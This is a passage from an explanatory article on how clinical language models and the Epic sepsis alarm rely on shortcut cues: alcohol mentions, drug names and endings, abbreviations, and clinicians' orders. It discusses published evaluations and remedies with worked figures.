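Deleting the alcohol mentions lowered errors for drinkers in every model, so the words clearly have some effect. But in every model except Qwen, more than half of the gap between drinkers and non-drinkers remained. Deleting the smoking mentions had a smaller effect, lowering errors for smokers by 2 to 5 points.

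The deletion may have been incomplete. One note in the collection reads "EtOH - a glass of wine 1-2x/month". The annotators marked "EtOH", an abbreviation for alcohol, as the main mention, and deleting only that would leave "a glass of wine" in the text. Deletion can also create a new cue. Without the word "alcohol", the sample note would state that the patient "occasionally uses", which sounds more like drug use than the original did. With three examples, Llama's error rate for non-drinkers rose from 11.7 to 16.2 percent after the deletion.

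The rest of the gap may reflect other differences between the patients. Notes about people who drink or smoke could contain more about past treatment, housing or legal trouble, any of which might affect a model's output. These notes may also be harder to read. Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner (2023), in *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health*, found that competing systems did worse on notes with several mentions of the same kind, which tended to describe more severe problems. They attribute the lower scores on drugs to varied wording, such as "cocaine remote" and "smokes MJ". The word "smokes" would also appear in notes about tobacco.

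Even the correct answer can be unclear. In one of their examples, a sentence records both that a patient denied using drugs and that a drug test was positive, and the annotation scheme requires a separate entry for each.

### Men and women

Sakib and colleagues also compared error rates by the patient's gender, taken from the MIMIC database. Among drinkers, Llama-70B without examples wrongly reported drug use for 71 percent of men and 54 percent of women. Among smokers, the figures were 67 and 51 percent. The gap persisted with three examples and in the trained Llama-8B. But Qwen made more errors for women who drank (68 percent) than for men who drank (61 percent).

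They conclude that the models use gender as a signal, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the alcohol words. The percentages imply only 41 women among the 145 drinkers, so the margin of error on the 17-point gap is about 18 points. Llama-70B without examples also had almost the same error rate for men and women who did not drink. Men's notes may simply describe heavier drinking or mention tobacco more often. A direct test would change only the pronouns and gendered words such as "wife".

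### Remedies in the prompt

Sakib and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. The first was chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. The second warned the model never to assume that one behavior implies another and to extract only what the note states. The third raised the number of examples from three to as many as eight. Each cell shows the error rate for drinkers, then for non-drinkers.

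| Prompt | Llama-70B | Med42-70B | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples | 48% / 12% | 67% / 16% | 63% / 47% |
| Chain of thought | 34% / 7% | 48% / 7% | 29% / 20% |
| Warning | 41% / 5% | 63% / 17% | 34% / 22% |
| Up to eight examples | 46% / 11% | 63% / 16% | 37% / 26% |

Chain of thought worked best for drinkers in all three models. The paper compares Llama's rate of 34 percent with its rate of 66 percent without examples, but the chain-of-thought prompt also included examples, which alone had reduced the rate to 48 percent. The step-by-step instruction therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 32-point reduction.

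The warning made Llama report drug use less often in both groups, but the gap between them narrowed only from 37 to 35 points. That looks more like general caution than less reliance on alcohol as a cue. Chain of thought narrowed the gap to 27 points. By the same calculation as before, 3 errors remained among the 146 patients with neither habit and 30 among the 86 with both.

The paper reports only false-positive rates, so it is unknown how many more drug users the models miss when these remedies are applied. Sakib and colleagues chose this measure because a false record of drug use can stigmatize a patient and affect their care. But a model that labeled every note "none" would have a false-positive rate of zero, so judging a remedy also requires knowing the share of real drug users the model still identifies.

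Chain-of-thought prompting could also considerably reduce overall performance. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks and found that it lowered the average scores of 82 models. Stronger models lost less, and GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points. This finding is compatible with the earlier one because the scores reflect missed information as well as false reports, and a model that reasons step by step might make fewer unsupported claims but overlook more.

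*Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction* (Martin, Feng and Peng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on labeling reports on suicides and found that detailed rules had mixed effects. One label, household substance abuse, applies only if the victim was a child and someone else in the home used the substance. When the prompt gave the label's name without the rules, GPT-5.2 tended to apply it to any mention of substance use, and its F1 score was 0.31. That prompt also told the model to answer "yes" when in doubt, which probably added to the errors. With the full rules, the F1 score rose to 0.81. For another label, "other addiction", the full rules lowered the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.68. Martin and colleagues suspect that the examples in the rules were too narrow, so the model rejected valid cases that did not match them.

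A later experiment on the same collection of social histories also points to missed cases. Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026), in *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the annotators' full guidelines and 50 examples, and took a majority vote over three answers. The model missed about 26 percent of the drug-use details the annotators had marked, compared with 11 percent of the alcohol details. About 12 percent of the drug-use details it reported were wrong. The scoring included details such as the type and amount of a drug, so these figures do not measure how many drug users the model overlooked.

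Prompting also works better against some kinds of cues than others. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought prompts did not substantially reduce the influence of stigmatizing language in notes on models' clinical decisions. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral terms worked even less well.

### The same test for a medicine

The same design can also test treatment cues. Doctors prescribe topiramate, for example, both for epilepsy and to prevent migraine. To test whether a classifier infers epilepsy from the drug's name, a researcher would collect notes on patients without epilepsy, split them by whether they mention topiramate, and compare the false-positive rates.

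| Invented figures, patients without epilepsy | Notes | Labeled as epilepsy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topiramate mentioned | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Topiramate not mentioned | 320 | 16 | 5% |
| The same 80 notes with the name hidden | 80 | 12 | 15% |

The gap between the first two groups is 30 points. Hiding every mention of the drug removes 20 of them, so the name accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. The other 10 points could come from the patients' migraines, because people with migraine see neurologists, have brain scans and sometimes describe visual disturbances that resemble a seizure.

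A closer comparison group would help check this. If 60 of the 320 patients without topiramate take propranolol for migraine, and the classifier labels 9 of them as having epilepsy, their rate is also 15 percent, which supports the explanation. Matching on the disease still leaves differences in age, severity and the doctor's writing style. Word substitution avoids these by changing the drug name within a single note.

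The researcher would also need people to check which patients have epilepsy, because billing codes miss some diagnoses. If 8 of the 80 topiramate patients had epilepsy without a code, and the classifier labeled all 8 as having epilepsy, those labels would be correct, so the actual false-positive rate would be 20 of 72, or 28 percent. Missing codes inflate the rate mainly in the topiramate group, since patients on an epilepsy drug are more likely to have uncoded epilepsy.

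Some gap may be acceptable in a diagnostic tool, because patients who take topiramate are more likely to have epilepsy. This reasoning does not apply to Sakib and colleagues' models, whose task, like medical coding, was to report what the note stated.

A test of a remedy should include patients who do have epilepsy. Suppose a warning in the prompt lowers the false positives in the topiramate group from 28 to 12, but the classifier finds only 75 of 100 patients with epilepsy instead of 90. The warning has prevented 16 false labels in that group and caused 15 more missed diagnoses. A hospital using the classifier to suggest charts for review would probably reject that tradeoff, while one that submitted its labels automatically might accept it.

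## Swapped drug names and ambiguous abbreviations: tests of what a language model reads in a word

Hiding a drug name removes information from a note, so the prediction may change for good reason. A substitution test instead replaces the name with another word. If a researcher replaces "levetiracetam", an epilepsy drug, with its brand name Keppra, the note still describes the same patient on the same treatment, so the prediction should stay the same. The reverse test keeps the word but changes its meaning in context, for example by moving the drug from the patient's medication list to the mother's. The drug should then affect the prediction much less.

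### Reading the result of a substitution

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of epilepsy for a patient who has had a blackout, and a researcher changes only the sentence about the drug.

| Sentence in the note (invented figures) | Probability of epilepsy |
|---|---|
| "Takes levetiracetam" | 0.90 |
| "Takes Keppra" | 0.89 |
| "Takes amlodipine" (a blood-pressure drug) | 0.40 |
| "Mother takes levetiracetam" | 0.86 |

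Using the brand name barely changes the probability, so this classifier does not depend on one spelling. But the probability falls by 0.50 when the patient takes amlodipine instead, so the classifier depends heavily on the treatment. It also barely distinguishes the patient's drugs from the mother's. A classifier can pass the brand-name test while relying on a treatment cue, and one that recognizes more synonyms can detect that cue in more notes.

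If a model fails the brand-name test, the spelling of the drug's name affects its output, but the diagnosis may not depend on the drug itself. To test that, the researcher has to replace the drug with amlodipine, and preferably with several other drugs in turn, because amlodipine itself suggests high blood pressure. As with masking, the researcher has to change every mention at the same time.

### Brand and generic names in exam questions

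Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, ran the brand-name test on multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. They called the resulting benchmark RABBITS. A physician chose one brand name for each of 525 generic drugs, a program made the replacements, and two physicians removed questions that no longer made sense.

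Automatic replacement caused many errors. Some brand names, such as "Today", are ordinary words. Others belong to creams and cannot replace an intravenous drug. Insulin is also a hormone that the body makes, so a brand name cannot replace every mention of it. Nearly all of the 726 questions that remained after the review had originally used generic names, so Gallifant and colleagues reported only the change from generic to brand.

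The 23 models lost about 4 percentage points on average. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6 to 69.7 percent, and GPT-4o fell from 90.4 to 87.4 percent, a net loss of 21 questions. Gemini 1 Pro gained 4 points, and the table lists GPT-3.5 at an implausible 97 percent, well above GPT-4o, so the results for individual models should be read with some caution. The general decline is clear, since 21 of the 23 models did worse.

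In a separate quiz, the larger models matched brand names with generic names more than 97 percent of the time, so they had learned most of the pairs. Gallifant and colleagues suspect the models had memorized exam questions. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for runs of eight words from each question, and found overlap for 99 percent of the MedQA test questions and 34 percent of those in MedMCQA. Versions of Llama 3 with additional medical training also lost more accuracy than the originals. One 8-billion-parameter version fell from 85 to 70 percent, while the original fell from 60 to 53.

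But memorization does not explain everything. Llama-3-70B lost 11.5 points on MedMCQA but only 2.4 on MedQA, although MedQA had far more overlap. Gallifant and colleagues attribute this difference to contamination too, perhaps because a model can recognize a thoroughly memorized question despite one changed word. But if heavy memorization makes the drop smaller, a large drop is not a clear sign of memorization. Question length may also matter, because MedQA questions are mostly long patient descriptions with other clues, while many MedMCQA questions are a single sentence.

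Another possible cause is that models are less familiar with brand names. The median generic name appeared 136,682 times in Dolma and the median brand name 698 times. A model may know that Keppra is levetiracetam but have seen little text about what Keppra does. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports a gap outside exams. On an external test set, one specialized classifier's odds of a correct answer were about half as high for brand names as for generic names.

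RABBITS provides little evidence about diagnosis from notes. The program also replaced names in the answer options, so some questions require the model to infer a treatment from a disease rather than a disease from a drug. And a discharge summary may name the same drug several times, next to the diagnosis and the laboratory results.

In *Reliability of large language model knowledge across brand and generic cancer drug names* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested models on a task closer to diagnosis. They wrote 60 case templates about patients on cancer immunotherapy who develop a new symptom, and turned them into 2,438 questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o listed three possible diagnoses and, separately, rated from 1 to 4 how likely the symptom was to be an immune side effect of the treatment. Switching between brand and generic names made little difference to the diagnoses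 or the ratings.

That is good evidence that the models treated the two names alike, but every case included immunotherapy, so the study does not show how much the diagnosis depended on it. Replacing the immunotherapy with a drug that does not cause such side effects would have shown this. The models would have been right to rely on the immunotherapy, because it came before the symptom and could have caused it. The same study found no difference between names when the models had to spot dangerous drug combinations, but they were right less than 26 percent of the time with four options. That is close to guessing, which would also produce no difference between names.

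The RABBITS models all date from mid-2024 or earlier. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) ran a related test on small models, swapping professional and everyday medical terms. The open models' scores fell by 1.8 points on average, and GPT-4.1-Nano's did not fall. Adding false information to the question lowered their scores by 6.8 and 8.0 points, respectively. Even small models therefore now seem fairly robust to changes of wording, although ordinary medical terms may be easier for them than brand names.

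A replacement can also add too much information. *TxAgent* (2025) tested models on questions that replaced the drug's name with a description of what the drug treats, how it works and when doctors should avoid it. GPT-4o identified the right drug 55.8 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 23.6 percent. This is a reasonable test of drug knowledge, but in a diagnostic test the description would reveal the disease.

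### What models infer from drug-name endings

Many generic names end in a standard syllable or two that indicates the drug's class. Penicillin-type antibiotics end in "-cillin", and beta blockers, which slow the heart, end in "-olol". In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models infer from the ending alone. For each of 653 real drugs from an American Medical Association list, they invented a name by attaching the drug's ending to a meaningless beginning, as in "dimicillin". As a control, they gave the same beginning a meaningless ending, as in "dimiglimto".

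Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, did two tasks. They chose a definition for the name from four options, including "non-existent drug", and they answered a patient's question about whether the drug was effective for a certain condition. The models gave more answers that fit the ending, or that treated the drug as real, for the invented drugs than for the meaningless controls. On the definitions, the larger models relied on the ending more than the 7-billion-parameter models did. Some models accepted "tablecillin", which adds the ending to an everyday word.

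Two models with medical training, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, were the most likely to accept invented drugs as real, and they often treated even the meaningless controls as medicines. Telling models to reason first made them less likely to accept invented drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

Models may rely on the ending for real drugs too. To measure this, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name and recorded the probability p that the model gave to the correct definition, or to "yes" when the question was whether the drug works. With R for real and N for nonsense, and the stem before the ending, the scores are:

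ending score = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

stem score = (p_RN − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

whole-name score = (p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

They averaged each score over ten sets of nonsense replacements. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for the real name, 0.70 with only the ending real, 0.20 with only the stem real and 0.10 with neither. The ending score is then (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the model's response to the name comes from the ending alone. The other two scores are 0.125 each, and the three always add up to 1.

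Mo and colleagues assigned each drug to the category with the highest score, unless the top two were too close or the real name did not produce a reliably higher probability than nonsense. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters, all open because the method needs access to the models' probabilities. Each cell shows the share of drugs for the definition task, then for the question about effectiveness.

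| Main source of the response | Olmo 3 | Qwen2.5 | Meditron3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 18% / 12% | 32% / 17% | 31% / 6% |
| Whole name | 18% / 26% | 24% / 29% | 23% / 15% |
| No reliable difference from nonsense | 59% / 51% | 38% / 40% | 37% / 73% |

*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, describes the last row as drugs for which the model showed little sign of specific knowledge. Drugs can also fall in that row for other reasons. Meditron3's figure is 73 percent largely because it answered "yes" for nearly any string of letters, so real names could not score much higher than nonsense. The row also includes drugs whose results varied too much among the ten replacements.

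When the three models relied mainly on the ending of a drug's name, they chose the correct definition for 74 to 85 percent of the drugs, about as often as when they relied on the whole name. Ai2 notes that relying on endings is not necessarily a problem, since they carry real information about a drug's class. It becomes a problem when drugs with the same ending have different effects. For example, Olmo described antazoline, an antihistamine, as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is what naphazoline does.

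To reach a diagnosis, the model would also have to infer the disease from the drug class. Beta blockers treat high blood pressure, irregular heart rhythms and migraine, so "-olol" alone cannot establish which one a patient has. Mo and colleagues did not test this step. Their results do suggest that a list of known drug names is an unreliable way to keep treatment cues out of a note, because a new drug missing from the list could still reveal its class to the model through the ending of its name.

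Some models also answer questions about unfamiliar new drugs when they should decline. *CLINIC* (2025) describes a test of this with real drugs that regulators approved after the models' training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, while small open models and medical models did poorly.

The models' explanations rarely reveal their use of endings. Mo and colleagues took 70 ending-driven drugs for each of the three models and had the models explain their choices. The models chose the correct definition in 172 of the 210 answers, but only 7 of those 172 mentioned the ending. With invented names, where the ending was the only clue, 22 of the 109 correct answers mentioned it. A developer who reads only the explanations would therefore miss most of these cases.

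Substituting names inside the network gave similar results. Mo and colleagues copied internal values from a run on a name with a real ending into a run on a name with a nonsense ending, much as Eshuijs and colleagues did with actors' names. In Olmo, the early-middle layers combined the ending with the rest of the name, and later layers passed the result on to the answer. Adjusting the values in layer 8 along a single direction made the model reject 84 percent of the invented drugs it had strongly accepted, and adjusting them in the opposite direction made it accept 76 percent of those it had strongly rejected. The first adjustment might make a model less likely to accept unfamiliar names, but it could also make the model worse at recognizing rare drugs that do exist.

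### Chinese medicines with misleading names

Traditional Chinese medicine is a harder case because real products can have misleading names. "New Snow Tablets", for example, contain no snow. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the ingredients of 220 products from China's official pharmacopoeia and concluded that the models rely mainly on names.

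Some answers fit this conclusion. Asked for the ingredients of Saiga Horn Capsules, one model listed only saiga horn, although the capsules have ten ingredients. But the models also listed common herbs too often, an error that would occur whatever the product's name. Licorice is in 55 of the 220 products, and one model listed it for 153. Li and colleagues give examples of literal reading but don't count them, so the share of errors that comes from names is unknown.

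In their second test, the researchers asked the models to answer yes or no to whether a list of ingredients was correct. For half of the products, they had replaced half of the ingredients. Four models scored exactly 50 percent because they answered "yes" every time. These models failed to do the task, so this test doesn't settle what the models read in the name either.

Giving one of those four models the relevant pharmacopoeia entries raised its score to 82 percent. It accepted all 110 correct lists, but also 39 of the 110 false ones (calculated from the published figures). The new prompt also told the model not to take names literally or assume common herbs, so the entries may not account for all of the improvement.

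A substitution test could separate the effect of a product's name from other influences on the model's output. A researcher could ask the model to list the ingredients of the same product under its real name, an invented name that mentions a different herb, and a neutral code. If the listed ingredients changed to match the herb in the name, the model would be inferring them from the name's literal meaning. The same test would work for diagnosis, since some products are named after their purpose. For example, Huganning roughly means "liver protection", and a classifier could infer liver disease from that name without having learned anything about the product.

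### Abbreviations with several meanings

A drug name normally refers to one substance, but the same abbreviation can stand for a disease, a treatment or something unrelated to either. Abbreviations therefore suit the reverse test, which changes the surrounding text but keeps the letters.

| Text in an invented note | Meaning | Diagnosis if the letters always name one disease |
|---|---|---|
| "moderate MS on echo" | Mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve | Multiple sclerosis |
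| "MS 2 mg IV for pain" | Morphine sulfate | Multiple sclerosis |
| "sat 97% on RA" | Room air | Rheumatoid arthritis |
| "RA pressure 8" | Right atrium, a chamber of the heart | Rheumatoid arthritis |
| "PD catheter site clean" | Peritoneal dialysis | Parkinson's disease |

Peritoneal dialysis replaces the work of failing kidneys, so "PD" in the last row is a treatment cue for kidney failure. A classifier that reads it as Parkinson's disease adds a wrong diagnosis and misses evidence that the patient probably has kidney failure.

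A language model can usually work out an abbreviation's meaning from nearby words, but its training has to reward it for doing so. Suppose that in a neurology clinic, 190 of 200 notes with "MS" refer to multiple sclerosis. A classifier that always reads "MS" as multiple sclerosis is right 95 percent of the time there, so training on those notes does little to make it use context. On a heart ward, where perhaps 10 of 200 such notes refer to multiple sclerosis, the same rule is right 5 percent of the time. As with semaglutide, the same word has become a much less reliable cue.

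Classifiers also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognize an abbreviation. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* gives an example from BioBERT, a model trained to mark disease names. It found "anterior infarction" and "inferior infarction" but missed "ANT-MI" and "INF-MI" in the parentheses right after them. The paper traces the error to how "MI" was labeled in the training data. It attributes 36 of 100 sampled errors to similar statistical cues in the data. A model that missed these abbreviations would probably also have trouble with "NSTEMI".

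Such misses matter for coding because the abbreviation may be the only statement of the diagnosis. *ACE-ICD* (Le, Haddadan and Thieu, 2025) found that 22 percent of the passages professional coders had marked as evidence in MDACE contained an abbreviation. In one MIMIC summary, the only evidence for a urinary tract infection was "uti", in a sentence about starting vancomycin and ceftriaxone for a possible infection. An earlier coding model, KEPT, missed the code despite the mention of two antibiotics.

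### How accurately models expand abbreviations

One remedy is to have a language model write out every abbreviation. Le and colleagues tested how well models do this without being given examples. They used MIMIC discharge summaries in which other researchers had replaced full terms with abbreviations, so the correct expansions were known.

| Model | Abbreviations detected | Expanded exactly | Expanded exactly or nearly so |
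|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84.5% | 18.8% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.3% | 31.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9% | 46.3% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.5% | 60.8% | 64.7% |

Detecting an abbreviation was much easier than expanding it. The largest model's mistakes included "previous medical symptoms" for "pms" (premenstrual syndrome) and "office of personnel administration" for "opa", an airway device. But the scoring was strict, so the true accuracy was higher than 65 percent, though the paper doesn't estimate by how much. "Deep vein thrombosis" failed the exact test because the original text had "deep venous thrombosis", and "angiography" failed even the looser test because the original had "angiogram".

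The test notes may also have been easier than ordinary ones, since a clinician had originally written these terms in full. Clinicians probably abbreviate most when they are in a hurry, and then the surrounding text gives fewer clues. However, these Llama models are from 2024, and current models are probably considerably better.

Le and colleagues then used the expanded notes to train a coding model, in effect turning the substitution test into a training goal. The model read each note in both versions and received a penalty when its predictions differed:

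loss = ½ (error on original + error on expanded note) + α × disagreement between the two predictions.

The constant α, set at 0.05, controls the weight of the penalty. On the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes, the F1 score rose from 73.5 to 75.0, and the new model found the urinary tract infection that KEPT had missed. Most of the improvement came from penalizing disagreement between two slightly different runs on the original note, which gave 74.7 without expanding any abbreviations. With expansions from the 1-billion-parameter model, which were mostly wrong, the score fell to 73.9.

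These wrong expansions entered only the training data. Expanding abbreviations in notes just before classification is riskier. If a program turns "MS" into "multiple sclerosis" in a note about a heart valve, the classifier receives a plain statement of the wrong diagnosis. An attribution method applied to the expanded note would then highlight "multiple sclerosis", which would look like excellent evidence to anyone who had not seen the original. Developers who expand abbreviations at this stage should keep the original text next to each expansion so that reviewers can check whether the clinician wrote the diagnosis or the program added it.

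## Sepsis, mortality and admission: models that read what clinicians have already done

Some models that predict sepsis, death or hospital admission take clinicians' orders and decisions as input. They use structured records rather than text, with each drug order, laboratory result and diagnosis code stored as a separate entry in a table. But a vancomycin order in a table reflects the same decision as the word "vancomycin" in a note, so either can serve as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Orders also have a recorded time, unlike the sentences in a discharge summary, so researchers can check whether a prediction came before or after the clinician acted. They have done this for a sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals use.

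### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Its early symptoms are vague, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems makes medical record software that serves 54 percent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn clinicians in advance. The model is a logistic regression that combines weighted inputs, including antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. It updates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes.

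The label Epic trained the model to predict also depended on clinicians' actions. NHLBI, a US government research institute, describes Epic's definition of sepsis as based on treatment and care. A decision to treat could therefore affect both the model's input and its target, much as a discharge summary provides both the text a classifier reads and the basis for the coder's label.

The first large outside test used diagnostic criteria from US health agencies instead. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, which means a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of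 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60 percent of the missed patients still received antibiotics in time. These figures let us compare how the model performed for patients whom clinicians treated promptly and for those they did not.

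| Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Missed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in time | about 660 | about 1,025 | 39% |
| No antibiotics in time | 183 | about 684 | 21% |

The model flagged a smaller share of the patients who most needed an alarm. A model that reacts to antibiotics would produce this pattern, but a sound model might too, because the sickest patients have the most abnormal vital signs and clinicians treat them first.

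Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. It also said the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

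The argument about the threshold does not affect the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients. The 183 patients are a fairer point in the model's favor, but finding them would have meant alerts in about 6,900 stays, or roughly 38 stays for each of these patients.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise. Later tests at other hospitals mostly support the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Results varied widely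 among hospitals.

### Scoring only the predictions made before treatment

An AUROC of 0.63 may still give too much credit, because clinicians often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, introduced a time-cut test that excludes the predictions made after that point:

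1. Collect every score that the model produced during the stay.
2. Find the time when the patient first met the criteria for sepsis.
3. Find the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues used antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures, and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.
4. Discard all scores after whichever of these two times came first.
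5. Take the highest remaining score for each stay and calculate the AUROC.

In this invented example, the alarm goes off at a score of 6.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | | 3 |
| 10:00 | | 4 |
| 10:30 | Doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics | |
| 11:00 | | 14 |
| 12:00 | Patient meets the criteria for sepsis | |
| 13:00 | | 21 |

The patient's highest score over the whole stay is 21. The highest score before the criteria are met is 14, which a conventional evaluation counts as an hour's warning. The highest score before the doctor's orders is only 4, so the model misses the patient if only scores from before the orders are counted.

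Kamran and colleagues applied the test to 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria.

| Scores included | AUROC | Patients with sepsis flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
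| Before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5 percent of the model's alerts were correct, and 4.9 percent of all stays involved sepsis, so an alert gave clinicians almost no information.

The researchers also set the cutoff at one kind of order at a time. The AUROC was 0.53 before the first blood culture and 0.61 before the first order for fluids, almost the same as before the criteria were met. It was 0.49 with the cutoff at either of the two tests and 0.55 at either of the two treatments. Orders for tests may therefore also be cues, which a developer who removes only the drugs would leave in place. But clinicians also tend to order tests first, so the lower AUROCs may partly reflect the model having less time and data.

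The second explanation also applies to the main result. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first suspicious order, and 79 when they met the criteria. Using each patient's highest score could also put patients with sepsis at a disadvantage, because a longer period offers more chances of a high score. Half of them met the criteria within 5 hours, whereas the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. This might explain an AUROC below 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many validations use such patient-level scores and that most lack a comprehensive approach.

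To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut to the first order. Because this model could not use orders from the current stay, its loss of 0.09 reflects how much harder early prediction is. Epic's model lost 0.15, so by this rough calculation, more than half of its loss comes from the difficulty of the task and the other 0.06 from reliance on what clinicians had done. The time-cut test shows how useful a model is before treatment, but explaining a drop in performance requires a comparison of this kind.

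### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), the company began work on it in February 2021, a few months before the critical study came out. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cites documents in which Epic describes the new version as relying less on antibiotic orders and recommends training it on each hospital's own data. The new version combines many small decision trees and uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis.

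Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model in 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. They included an analysis with a time cutoff at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The last two columns use a threshold that identifies 60 percent of patients with sepsis.

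| Health system | AUROC before the criteria were met | AUROC before clinicians acted | Median warning before clinicians acted | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

The new version performed much better than the first, even allowing for the different definition of sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians acted at the University of Michigan, the first version's AUROC had fallen to 0.47, while the new version's was still 0.80. When Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, the new one also did better at all four systems. The warning times cover only patients whom the model flagged correctly.

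The figures leave out some difficult cases. The study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, because Epic advises ignoring scores from that hour if a blood count is not yet available. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of all patients with sepsis, depending on the health system. False alarms also remain common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours.

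A second evaluation shows how much the time-cut test depends on the definition of onset. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts hospital network without showing clinicians the scores. They defined the onset of Sepsis-3 as the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, and their main analysis stopped there. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, which is fairly good evidence of early prediction. It did not fall when the researchers discarded predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but this adds little evidence because the extra cut could hardly have removed anything.

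Cutting at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75, but Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis. The drop is hard to interpret because another measure of accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients analyzed, so the cut may have changed which patients were being compared. The new version's inputs still include the drugs patients have received, so it could still be relying partly on treatment.

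A deeper problem is that both studies apply the Sepsis-3 label only if a clinician suspected an infection. In the study by Wong and colleagues, this means a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated is labeled as not having it, so flagging that patient counts as a false alarm. Neither study can therefore show how well the model finds patients whom clinicians miss altogether. Measuring that would require doctors to review the charts of untreated patients.

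Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organizations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Standing on clinicians' shoulders or looking over them

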